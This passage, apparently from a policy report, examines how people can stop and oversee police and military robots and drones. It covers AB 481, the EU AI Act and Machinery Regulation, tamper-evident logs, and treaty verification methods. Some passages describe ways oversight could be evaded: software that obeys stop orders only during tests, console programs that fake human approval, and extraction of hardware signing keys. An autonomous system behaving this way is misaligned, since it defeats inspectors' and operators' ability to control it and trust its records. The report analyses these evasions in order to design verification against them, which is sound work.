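The entry suggests that the city's robots may be unreliable. Five of the 17 robots listed do not work, and judging by the purchase dates, five of the seven models are past their expected life of eight to ten years. Old robots can still be safe if someone maintains and tests them, but the policy gives only an annual maintenance cost of $1,445 and no test results.

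If the council finds that a type of equipment no longer meets the law's standards, it must either refuse to renew the authorisation for that type or require changes to the policy. The law defines a type by the manufacturer's model number, so a council can vote to withdraw one faulty model and leave the others in service. The vote can't stop a robot that is malfunctioning at the time, and it doesn't affect the same model in other cities.

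The system also depends on timely reports. 48 Hills' *Cops used robots for search warrants, and now want a robot dog* (2024) complained that San Francisco's police had issued one annual report months late. Later reports seem to have been more timely. According to the San Francisco Police Department's *AB481 Annual Report 2025* (2026), the department released its 2025 report on 22 January 2026 and announced two public meetings. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors later approved that report in its *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* (2026).

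The law has gaps too. State agencies must publish a policy and send it to the governor, but they do not need a council's approval or have to file an annual report. The law also exempts general equipment that the federal Defense Logistics Agency does not control, and a police force might argue that this covers an ordinary shop-bought drone. The phrase "remotely piloted" fits a robot that patrols by itself less well than one driven by an officer. An amendment that took effect in January 2025 revised the entry on acoustic and electroshock devices but did not change this wording. An armed robot would be covered whether or not an officer drives it, as a weaponised vehicle.

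### State bans and makers' pledges

Other US states regulate weapons on police drones directly. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on them in 2015 but did not ban others, such as tear gas. Illinois banned both lethal and non-lethal weapons in 2023. A full ban is easier to enforce, because whether a weapon is "less lethal" depends on the dose, the distance and the person it hits. An unarmed drone can still injure someone, so police in Illinois also need a reliable way to stop one.

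In an open letter in October 2022, six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree, pledged not to arm their general-purpose mobile robots or help others do so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses when possible. The companies had a commercial interest in the pledge as well as an ethical one, since people who fear armed robots are less likely to accept unarmed ones at work.

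The pledge would not have prevented the Dallas killing. Remotec, which made that robot, did not sign it, and the police attached the explosives themselves long after the sale. The companies that signed also wrote that they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. No regulator enforces the pledge. A maker could put it into sales contracts and refuse software updates or repairs to a customer who broke it, but this would rely on the supplier's control over machines it has sold, with the drawbacks that F-35 buyers face.

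A manufacturer's position can change quickly. In June 2022, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon, which makes the Taser, announced a drone that would carry one. Most of the company's ethics board resigned within days, and Axon paused the project, which left it free to resume later.

### The stop duty in the EU's AI Act

EU law comes closer to requiring a stop button. Article 14 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to intervene or interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For a drone in flight, this suggests a controlled landing or a return home, since cutting its power would make it fall. The article sets no time limit and no maximum failure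 rate.

The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate", and to inform the distributors and, where applicable, the users. "Recall" here means taking back a faulty model, as carmakers do. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities. The words "as appropriate" leave the initial choice of remedy to the company, which may prefer a software repair to an expensive withdrawal.

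Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but it does not exclude police. A recital confirms that a military system comes under the Act if it is used for law enforcement, even temporarily, so an army would lose the exemption for a robot if it lent it to the police for a demonstration.

However, police use alone does not make a robot high-risk under the Act, which lists the uses that count, including identifying people remotely by their faces and assessing the reliability of evidence. A patrol robot that only steers around obstacles has no listed use. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, but most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft, and the EU has to write equivalent requirements into its aviation rules. The stop duty may therefore cover a drone's face-recognition software but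 not its flight software.

The duties do not apply yet. Police systems on the list were due to meet them from August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, postponed this to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Under the 2024 text, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

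### Emergency stops under the Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive in January 2027, is much more specific about stopping. Most machines need an emergency stop, except where one would not reduce the risk. The control must be easy to see and quick to reach. It must end the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new dangers, and it must work in every operating mode. Resetting the control may allow the machine to be restarted but must not restart it.

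Mobile machines have further requirements. A remotely controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if it receives no valid signal within a set time, which makes the heartbeat rule a legal requirement. The supervisor of an autonomous machine must be able to stop it remotely.

The regulation excludes machines specially designed and built for military or police purposes. A bomb-disposal robot developed for police therefore does not need the emergency stop that a warehouse robot must have. A four-legged robot sold mainly to factories remains covered even when a police force buys it. The exclusion makes some sense for weapons, because a suspect could also press the emergency stop, but less for an unarmed patrol robot in a shopping street, where a bystander may be the first to see that it is injuring someone.

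| Machine | AI Act's stop duty | Machinery Regulation's emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb-disposal robot built for police | Only if its software has a listed high-risk use | No |
| Four-legged robot built for general use | For listed uses. Its safety software will come under the Machinery Regulation | Yes |
| Police drone | Only if its software has a listed high-risk use | Largely no, because aviation rules cover drones |
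| Robot built for and used only by an army | No | No |

The 2026 law also moved AI-enabled machinery largely out of the AI Act. By August 2028, the European Commission must add the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements will not apply to robots built for police unless the EU also narrows the exclusion.

### A police drone fails above a crowd

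Suppose a San Francisco police drone weighing 1.5 kg is hovering 60 m above a packed square when one of its motors starts to fail. The pilot is the only person who can stop it in time. The department's programme manager has authority over all the department's drones, but would have to reach the pilot first.

If the pilot cuts the power, the drone hits the crowd about 3.5 seconds later with roughly 880 joules of energy, ignoring air resistance. That is about 26 times the higher of two US injury limits for small drones flying over people, which is 34 joules. The nearest clear ground is 200 m away, or 20 seconds at 10 m/s. If the motor has a 1 per cent chance of failing completely in each second, the chance that the drone falls on the crowd during that flight is 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰). Descending on the spot at 3 m/s also takes 20 seconds and carries the same risk of a fall, though from a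 lower height on average. However, the drone then lands among people even if the motor keeps working. Flying to the clear ground is the best of the three options unless officers can clear a space under the drone.

If the control link has also failed, the drone follows its lost-link setting. For a flight over a crowd, that setting should not be to land on the spot.

Afterwards the programme manager can ground every drone of that model in the department. The Board of Supervisors can withdraw its authorisation under AB 481, but other cities could keep flying the model until the manufacturer or the federal government acted. AB 481 does not require the manufacturer to do anything.

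Police flying under the ordinary rules for small drones must report a serious injury to the Federal Aviation Administration within ten days. The public might learn much less. AB 481 requires a summary of uses, complaints and policy violations, but a motor failure that hurts nobody may involve neither a complaint nor a violation. The UN principles on reporting and independent review may not apply either, because an accidental crash is not clearly a "use of force".

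The police hold the flight record. Courts and investigators can demand it, but AB 481 entitles the council and the public only to the annual summary. Journalists can request more under California's public records law. In 2023 a state appeals court ruled that police in Chula Vista could not treat all their drone video as exempt investigation records, though they could still withhold some of it.

In an EU city, the AI Act would probably not apply to a failed motor, but it would matter if the fault lay in high-risk software. The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as searching for a missing person. Suppose, after December 2027, police have permission to use it to look for a missing child, and the software makes the drone fly low over the crowd, following the wrong family. If the police have reason to think the system is dangerous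 even when they use it as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the supervising authority. The provider's duties under Article 20 then apply.

If someone is seriously hurt, the provider must generally report it within 15 days, or within ten if someone dies. Users have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and the supervising authority, usually a data protection authority for police systems, can ask to see them. But the police may withhold sensitive operational data from the provider, perhaps including video that shows why a drone followed a family.

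## Records that show whether a human kept control

When an attack goes wrong, investigators depend largely on records that the robot and its operator's console made at the time. The armed force or police department under investigation usually holds these records, which are useful only if they contain the right entries and nobody can alter them undetected.

### What a log has to contain

A log may show that a person ordered an attack without showing that the person could have stopped it. The operator may have approved the target and lost the link a second later. To judge whether a stop was possible, an investigator needs several kinds of entry:

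| Entry | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Sensor data | What was in front of the machine, such as a bus pulling up |
| The console's display | What the operator saw, including delays and wrong labels |
| The machine's proposals | Which targets the software suggested, and how confident it was |
| Orders, with times and names | Who approved the attack, and how long they took |
| Link status | When a stop order could have reached the machine |
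| Software version and settings | Which program was running, which limits applied and what the machine would do if its link failed |
| Stop orders and their results | Whether the machine received each order, accepted it and carried it out |

Records need a separate entry for what the display showed, because this can differ from the sensor data. A Patriot crew, for example, sees icons rather than the aircraft themselves. An investigator with only the radar data might blame the crew for missing something that never appeared on their screen.

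The console and the machine should both keep a log. Suppose the munition from the wave-off example, which needs 1.5 seconds to turn away, loses its link for a few seconds during the dive:

| Seconds before impact | Console's log | Munition's log |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Operator approves an attack on a truck | Approval arrives and the dive begins |
| 8 | Video shows a person beside the truck | Camera records the same person |
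| 4 | Replies from the munition cease | Messages from the console cease |
| 3 | Operator orders a stop, and the console keeps repeating it | No entry |
| 1.2 | Console is still repeating the order | Stop order arrives and the munition starts to turn |
| 0 | Signal ends | Munition explodes |

The console's log shows that the operator reacted in time, but not whether the munition failed to receive the order or received it and did not act on it. The munition's log shows only that an order arrived too late. Together, the two logs show that the link was at fault. Without the outage, the order would have arrived 2.5 seconds before impact, with a second to spare. The munition's log survives only if the munition transmits it in the last 1.2 seconds before impact.

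If nobody ordered a stop, an investigator can use the same entries to check whether one would have worked, by looking at when the link was up and whether enough time remained before impact. The times of the orders also give some idea of how carefully the operator was judging. An operator who approves a hundred proposals in a row, each within two seconds, could refuse them but is probably not considering them.

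Some weapons would need more than two logs. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes networks in which one component detects a possible target, another validates it and a third attacks, with roles that change with circumstances. An investigator would first have to find out which components took part, and would then need a log from each.

### How a hash seals a record

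A *hash* is a short code that a standard formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, turns a file of any size into 256 binary digits. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing a single digit of the file changes about half the digits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash.

An army can give an outside body the hash of a record today and keep the record secret. If the army produces the record a year later, the outside body computes its hash and compares it with the one it was given. If the two hashes match, the record has not changed.

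A hash normally reveals nothing about a record unless the record is very short. If a record can contain only "stop ordered" or "no stop ordered", an outsider could hash both versions and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents this.

### Gubrud and Altmann's scheme

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed using hashes to check whether a person had ordered an attack. They wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics concerned about military robots. Sauer (2013), in *ICRAC Working Paper Series launched*, called their proposal a "first conceptual sketch".

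They had in mind a treaty that would ban most autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones. Such a treaty is hard to verify, because turning a permitted weapon into a banned one may take only a change of software. Gubrud and Altmann considered it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon's software has no autonomous mode, and expected states to find any attempt far too intrusive. They proposed checking individual attacks afterwards instead:

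1. The operator's console records the video and data on the screen, the commands, and a view of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. These codes could be in physical keys without which the weapon does not work.
2. The state keeps the part of this recording that runs from just before the operator selects the target to the order to attack.
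3. A sealed device on the console stores a hash of that part and the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box", because its hardware and software would be public, and call the hash and time together a "use of force identifier".
4. The console sends the identifier to a second glass box on the weapon. This box also detects when the weapon fires, and stores the time and a hash of the weapon's own data.
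5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check that the boxes work and copy the identifiers.
6. If someone questions an attack, the organisation can ask the state for the record. The state may reveal only selected details, and the organisation uses the hash to check that they are genuine.

The order to attack has to come before the shot. If the weapon's recorder shows a shot with no earlier identifier from a console, the weapon may have fired by itself. This test needs accurate clocks. If a weapon fires 0.2 seconds after the order but its clock is 0.3 seconds behind the console's, the records will show the shot 0.1 seconds before the order, and the crew will wrongly appear to be at fault.

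The scheme's main strength is that the state must commit to its records before it knows which attacks anyone will question. It cannot rewrite a record after a scandal, and if it claims that a record never existed, the organisation can contradict it with the hash. In a later post, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that records of this kind, combined with routine inspections and national intelligence, should deter states from cheating.

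However, the scheme's records would not be enough to show whether a person could have stopped the attack. The main record ends with the order to attack, while the chance to call off a loitering munition comes in the seconds or minutes afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann also do not list the software version or stop orders among the items to record. Recording until impact and adding those items would easily fix both problems.

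They also claim that anyone who stole the organisation's database would get only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but each identifier also includes a time. The thief would learn when each attack took place and, by counting the identifiers, how many there had been, which could be useful to an enemy.

### Merkle trees

A state could avoid revealing those times by combining many hashes into one. The American computer scientist Ralph Merkle devised the usual method in 1979, now called a *Merkle tree*. With four records, A, B, C and D, it works like this:

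1. The state hashes each record separately.
2. It joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, then does the same with C and D.
3. It joins those two new hashes and hashes them again. The final hash is the *root*, and the state gives only this to the treaty organisation.

To prove later that C was in the set, the state hands over C, the hash of D, and the joint hash of A and B. The organisation hashes C, combines it with the hash of D, combines the result with the joint hash of A and B, and checks that the final hash matches the root. It learns nothing about the contents of the other three records.

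Each round of pairing halves the number of hashes, so 1,024 records need ten rounds to reach a single root. Proving that one record belongs to the set therefore takes ten hashes, one for each round. With SHA-256, those ten hashes occupy 320 bytes. Proving the same for one record in a million would take 20 hashes.

If a state lodged one root every day, whether or not it had attacked, an outsider could not tell from the roots when or how often it had attacked. But the root proves only that a record is in the set, not that the set is complete, so a state could leave out an embarrassing attack before computing the root. It helps to give every weapon and every firing a serial number, because an inspector can then ask why number 418 is missing.

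### How many records to check

An inspector who cannot read every record can check a random sample. Suppose 5 per cent of the records are defective, for example because the link status is missing or the times are impossible. As with trials of a stop function, the chance that *n* records are all sound is 0.95ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one defective record, the inspector needs:

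*0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4*

The inspector has to check 59 records. That number hardly depends on the size of the set, so it is enough for 1,024 records or for 100,000.

The state has to lodge the root before the inspector draws the sample. Otherwise it could wait to see which 59 records the inspector wants and correct those.

Sampling is good at exposing careless record-keeping but very poor at finding a single hidden crime. If only one of 1,024 records is defective, a sample of 59 has about a 6 per cent chance of including it, and the inspector would have to read 973 to have a 95 per cent chance. If someone questions a particular attack, the inspector should ask for the record of that attack directly, as Gubrud and Altmann propose.

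### False records and missing machines

A hash can confirm that a record has not changed since someone computed the hash, but it cannot confirm that the record was true. An operator could lend a colleague the identity key, or a technician could feed old video into the recorder. A state could let a weapon choose its own targets while a program on the console generated matching approvals that appeared to come from a human. The camera on the operator's hands would make such deception harder, but Gubrud and Altmann accept that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult.

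A munition that explodes destroys its own log. It can transmit entries during the flight, but not while an enemy is jamming its link, when its operator also cannot stop it. The missing logs are therefore likely to be from the attacks that people had the least control over.

Suppose an army launches 1,000 munitions and 200 disappear without sending their last log entries. Even if the other 800 logs are perfect, as many as 20 per cent of the flights could have gone wrong. Checking more of the 800 logs would not reduce that uncertainty.

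Before each launch, the army could lodge a hash of the munition's software version, time limit, permitted area and lost-link setting. If the munition disappeared, investigators could at least establish how its crew had set it. Ground vehicles could also carry a crash-proof recorder like those on airliners, but an enemy who captured the vehicle would also get the recorder.

### Newer hardware and confidential proofs

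Researchers and companies worked on several of these problems in 2025, though for cameras, phones and data centres, not for weapons.

Some cameras contain a chip that signs each picture as they take it, which makes it harder to substitute a false one before anyone computes a hash. But in September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates behind this feature on its Z6III camera, because a user had found that the multiple-exposure mode could make the camera sign an image from another source. A weapon's recorder could have similar faults, and its owner would have a much stronger motive to look for them.

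A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement identifying the program it is running. A glass box with such a processor could prove to a distant inspector that it still ran the agreed software. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl and colleagues used such hardware to test an AI model without its owner and the auditor having to trust each other with confidential data. A state could perhaps use it to rerun its targeting software on the sensor data from a disputed attack and prove the result without handing over the software.

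But in October 2025 another group of researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They connected equipment costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory, and extracted signing keys from current Intel and AMD server processors. Someone with such a key can sign false statements about the software. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a state always has to its own weapons, so inspectors would still need to examine the boxes for signs of tampering.

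A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone show that a hidden record meets some condition without revealing anything else about it. In July 2025 Google released code that lets people prove they are over 18 without giving their date of birth. A state might similarly prove that an authorised person approved an attack before the weapon fired, and that the link worked until five seconds before impact, while keeping the place and the target secret. If it did this for all 1,024 records, inspectors could find even one defective record without relying on a sample. Times and link status are simple enough for such proofs, but hours of video would need far more computing. A valid proof about a false record can still lead to a false conclusion.

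The idea most similar to the glass box is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues. They propose attaching separate monitoring devices to the chips in AI data centres, and combining these with security features inside the chips and with whistleblower programmes, so that verification does not depend on one method. They acknowledge that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested much of the technology. Applying it to munitions would be harder still, because a data centre stays in one place and inspectors can return to it.

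### The dispute over traceability and investigations

In September 2026, states at the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems argued about whether elements for a future agreement should mention traceability. The group's December 2025 draft had said that states must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of international humanitarian law, but not that the weapons had to be traceable. The chair's later draft added that the weapons' functioning and effects should be "predictable, explainable and traceable".

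Pakistan gave the fullest defence of this addition on 2 September, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026). It argued that nobody can investigate an attack effectively or hold individuals accountable unless traceability and explainability are built into the weapon. The chair agreed, saying that the draft contained such terms because individual responsibility is difficult to establish. Türkiye considered it legally unsettled which individual is responsible, and on what factual basis, when a weapon selects and engages a target without human intervention. A good log would provide the factual basis, but states would still have to agree on which individual is legally responsible.

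Russia, which had spoken before Pakistan, said it did not understand what the concepts meant or how anyone would apply them, though it offered to work on definitions. Israel and the United Arab Emirates also found them unclear. India had reservations about "traceable" but separately proposed that states trace weapons and keep records of them throughout their life, to keep them away from terrorists. Russia had a point about the lack of clarity, because India's proposal was about tracing who has a weapon, while the concept under discussion was about tracing who decided on an attack.

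States could define traceability fairly easily by agreeing on which entries every log must contain and how long to keep them. Explainability is harder to define. Investigators can run the software again on the same images and may find that it proposes the same truck. They can also alter the images to see what changes the result, but these tests may not fully explain why the software proposed the truck. France told the meeting that complete explainability may be neither possible nor necessary for weapons that use machine learning.

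Russia also wanted to delete the paragraph on investigations. It saw the word "must" as dictating to states what to do at national level, and called the paragraph an attempt to interfere in their internal affairs. The United States objected less strongly, saying that the draft presented good practice as a legal obligation and asking for "should". China and Türkiye also preferred "should". Belgium wanted to keep "must" but would accept adding "in accordance with international law".

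Pakistan answered that the draft prescribed no forum, institution or procedure, and that customary law already requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. Pakistan's argument seems better, since a state could comply through its existing military police and courts. The chair had also made clear that the paragraph covered only a state's own use of these weapons. But letting states decide how to investigate makes the paragraph weak as well as unintrusive, because each state would investigate itself using records that only it held.

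Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text left out predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The organisation blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. It does not list the paragraph on investigations among the cuts, so some version of that paragraph may have survived.

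According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said for the record before the group adopted the text that it should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme would require neither, because a hash of the software is enough to show later which version a weapon was running. A state could start depositing hashes with an outside body without waiting for a treaty.

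## What inspectors from another state could check

If two states agreed that people must be able to stop their armed robots, each would want evidence that the other was complying. But a drone that needs a person's approval to attack can look exactly like one that does not. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a study of how states could enforce limits on military AI, gives three reasons why inspectors struggle with such machines: even engineers may be unable to decipher software produced by machine learning, a running program leaves no visible mark, and states keep their best software secret.

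### Conversion by software

Suppose a drone finds and tracks vehicles with its camera, and an operator approves each attack. Its program contains a rule such as "dive if the target is locked and the operator has approved". Deleting the second condition turns the drone into an autonomous weapon without changing its airframe, camera, processor or warhead.

If a technician with a cable needs five minutes per drone, ten technicians can convert 2,000 drones in under 17 hours and change them back just as quickly. A wireless update might take minutes. A day's notice of an inspection would therefore give the hosts time to install whichever version they wanted the inspectors to see.

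A state's declaration of a weapon's purpose does not help much either. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair of the GGE recorded in September 2026 that the group's characterisation of these weapons depends on what a system "is capable of". The group had considered wording based on a system's purpose or primary function but did not adopt it. A state therefore cannot exempt a drone by promising that it will always ask an operator first. The chair's statement leaves open whether a drone that would need a five-minute update is already "capable", and inspectors would need an answer to that question.

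*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear arms control, which relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. AI has no equivalent measurements. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

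### What outsiders can see

Other states can still learn a good deal without reading any software.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of bases and factories | Where large robots are, and roughly how many | Anything small or under a roof |
| Hardware | Antennas, processors, a separate stop receiver | Whether the software uses them |
| Exercises | Machines halting or turning back | Whether a person gave the order |
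| Debris and captured machines | Parts, wiring and sometimes stored software | Whether other units are the same |
| Procurement papers | A required abort time or failure rate | Whether the delivered machine meets it |

A captured machine is probably the most informative evidence, because its captors can take it apart without permission. They could see whether the stop receiver has its own battery, or whether the self-destruct mechanism shares a detonator with the main fuze. However, the machine may have exploded, its memory may be encrypted, and its software may be several versions old.

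To judge how well a stop function works, inspectors would also need the current software version, the lost-link settings, the test results and some idea of who holds the keys. Only the owner can supply these, and it has good reasons not to. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) cite an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that the openness needed to reassure a rival may also reveal weaknesses the rival could exploit. Stop functions are an extreme case, because an inspector who learns the frequency and format of a stop order knows part of what an enemy would need to halt the fleet.

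*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes inspections of military production sites, but says that a lack of political will and the loss of privacy are likely to be large obstacles. It also suggests that states monitor the production and distribution of robots and their components, using financial data and occasional visits, as an early warning of automation. This monitoring could show that a state was building, for example, 50,000 armed robots a year, but not how many of them a person could stop.

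### Counting missiles under New START

The United States and Russia had a detailed inspection system under New START, a treaty signed in 2010 that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* and the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describe how it worked:

1. Twice a year, each side declared how many warheads it had deployed and at which bases.
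2. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk.
3. Inspectors arrived at a missile or submarine base at short notice, and the host told them how many warheads were on each deployed missile there.
4. The inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, but the number had to remain evident.

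Each side could make ten such "Type One" visits a year, including to air bases, and eight "Type Two" visits to sites that held only non-deployed systems. The negotiators settled even small matters in advance, such as allowing inspectors to bring flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

Ten missiles a year is a small sample, but the host did not know which ones the inspectors would choose. If one missile in ten had carried extra warheads, ten random inspections would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one such missile (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Over three years the chance would have been 96 per cent. The State Department believed this risk of detection could deter Russia from making false declarations.

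The system worked well while both sides took part. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that each side completed all 18 inspections in the treaty's first year and that together they exchanged 1,800 notifications. They paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia formally suspended American inspections in August 2022, and none took place after that, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar. The treaty expired in February 2026.

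In 2024, when inspections under New START were no longer being carried out, the State Department was highly confident that Russia had not greatly exceeded the treaty's limits, but thought that it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Without inspections, satellites and other national means of monitoring could rule out a large violation but not a small one. With robots, they could miss even a large violation, because an entire fleet would look the same from above after its software was changed.

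Identifiers would help inspectors count machines, but not check whether the machines stop on command. Identifiers would suit armed ground vehicles, since inspectors could pick serial numbers at random and notice if a vehicle was missing. They would be much harder to manage for cheap drones that a country builds by the million and loses within weeks.

Two features of New START are more useful. Covers on the warheads let the host prove one agreed fact while hiding everything else. A demonstration of a stop function could do the same, because inspectors can watch a vehicle halt without learning how its radio works. The United States also held a one-time exhibition to show Russia that its B-1B bombers could no longer use nuclear weapons. A state could hold a similar exhibition for a robot if the robot's wiring required approval to fire, for example through a firing circuit that only a separate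 receiver can close. Removing that requirement would then take tools and parts, not just a new software file, and would leave traces.

### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

New START's inspectors visited declared bases. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member can request a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory, including undeclared sites. The inspected state has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can block the request.

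Nuclear safeguards show the need for such a power. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that an earlier system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although each weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

Through routine inspections, the OPCW had confirmed by 2023 the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that members had declared. But in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no state requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations. Accusers probably feared that a request would reveal their intelligence sources, or that inspectors would find nothing and seem to clear the accused.

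After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018, the United States and its allies launched airstrikes within a week. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. The OPCW investigated chemical attacks in Syria through specially created missions. According to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, the OPCW has also quietly resolved many lesser problems, through anything from informal clarifications to technical assistance. So the threat of a challenge inspection may have some value even though no state has requested one.

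For robots, a challenge inspection could uncover a secret depot or an undeclared model, but it would be poor at detecting forbidden software. The host may take up to 108 hours after the inspectors enter the country to let them into the site. Meanwhile, they can check vehicles leaving the site, which helps catch someone removing drums of chemicals but not someone deleting a file. In that time, the ten technicians could convert their 2,000 drones back several times over. The rules also let the host protect its secrets by covering electronic equipment and logging off computers. Inspectors at a chemical plant may still be able to take samples, but at a robot depot the covered equipment would be what they needed to examine.

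### Reports and fact-finding under the Mine Ban Treaty

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty depends mostly on states reporting on themselves. Each party reports every year on its stockpile, its progress in destroying it and the technical characteristics of its mines. If another party doubts a report, it can ask for clarification through the UN Secretary-General. A majority of the parties can then send up to nine experts on a fact-finding mission of up to 14 days, but they never did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

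Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, though that total comes largely from their own reports. Outsiders have also exposed violations. After journalists and campaigners reported banned mines in Yemen, the government admitted in 2013 that its forces had laid them in 2011.

The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines outright, so one newly laid mine is evidence that somebody broke the rule. The CCW's landmine protocol permits some mines if few enough stay live, so an inspector would have to test hundreds to check compliance. A rule that robots must have a working stop function would be similarly hard to check, because a wrecked robot in a field does not show whether anyone could have stopped it.

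Annual reports would still be an easy first step. For each model, a state could declare how people can stop the robot, what it does when it loses its communications link, and when the state last tested both. Such a report would prove nothing by itself, but debris, leaks or a captured machine might later show that it was false.

### A demonstration on vehicles the inspectors choose

Suppose a state declares 400 armed ground vehicles of one model and invites inspectors to watch it stop and disable some of them:

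1. The host provides a list of serial numbers. When the inspectors arrive, they draw 20 at random.
2. Crews drive the 20 vehicles to a range. A lamp replaces the ammunition and lights up whenever the gun would have fired.
3. The inspectors decide when the operator gives the order. Each vehicle must halt within an agreed distance, the lamp must stay off, and the vehicle must refuse to restart until an authorised person restores it.
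4. The crews repeat the test with the control link cut, and again with a jammer at an agreed power and distance.

All 20 vehicles pass. The inspectors now know that those 20 vehicles stopped on command that day, at that distance and under that amount of jamming. They also know that the model has a stop function and that the host's crews can use it. They have learned considerably more than they could from a sales brochure or a signed declaration.

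The inspectors know much less about the 380 vehicles they did not test. If 20 of the 400 vehicles had a broken stop function, a sample of 20 would miss all of them about 35 per cent of the time. If all 20 pass, the inspectors can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than 55 of the 400 (about one in seven) are defective. They would have to test 55 vehicles to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 20 broken ones.

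Testing any one vehicle could reveal a fault in software that all the vehicles share. A bug that blocked one stop order in ten across the fleet would have only a 12 per cent chance of going unnoticed in 20 trials, but a bug that blocked one in 1,000 would almost certainly be missed.

These figures assume that the host is honest. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned on full pollution controls only during them. A vehicle that tracks its position could just as easily be programmed to obey every stop order on the test range and ignore some elsewhere. Inspectors can make this harder by choosing where and when to test, but they cannot choose a battlefield. The host could also keep undeclared vehicles.

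The result also goes out of date quickly. If the manufacturer updates the software every two weeks, inspectors who spent all 18 of New START's annual visits on this one model would still miss at least eight of the year's 26 versions. They could take a hash of the software during the demonstration and compare it with another at their next visit, as Mittelsteadt suggests. If the two matched, the vehicles would be running the demonstrated version on both days, but the host could have replaced it in between.

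Inspectors might settle for five abort tests of munitions that cannot land. Even if all five succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent.

### Looking inside the machine

Mittelsteadt's main proposal is to inspect only part of the software. A state would divide each weapon into *quarantine zones*, which stay secret, and *verification zones*, which inspectors may examine. In an armed drone, the part that releases the weapon would be in a verification zone. Inspectors would trace every wire and program that can send commands to that part. If a command to fire could come from a quarantine zone, they would assume that AI might issue it. A *checkpoint* between the zones could let navigation software pass on a target's coordinates but block it from commanding an attack.

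The same division would suit a stop function. A state that gives its stop controller a separate receiver, processor and battery for safety already has most of what a verification zone requires. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that many current weapons are too interconnected to divide this way, so states would have to design the zones into future models. Inspectors would also have to examine the operator's console, because a program there could imitate a person's approval.

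He also suggests looking for AI chips, which are easier to check than software. In 2021 he described this as a blunt first test. It is less precise now because Ukraine fits cheap guidance modules to drones whose pilots choose every target, so a processor capable of running AI no longer distinguishes autonomous weapons from others. Ordinary processors can also run AI in a small drone.

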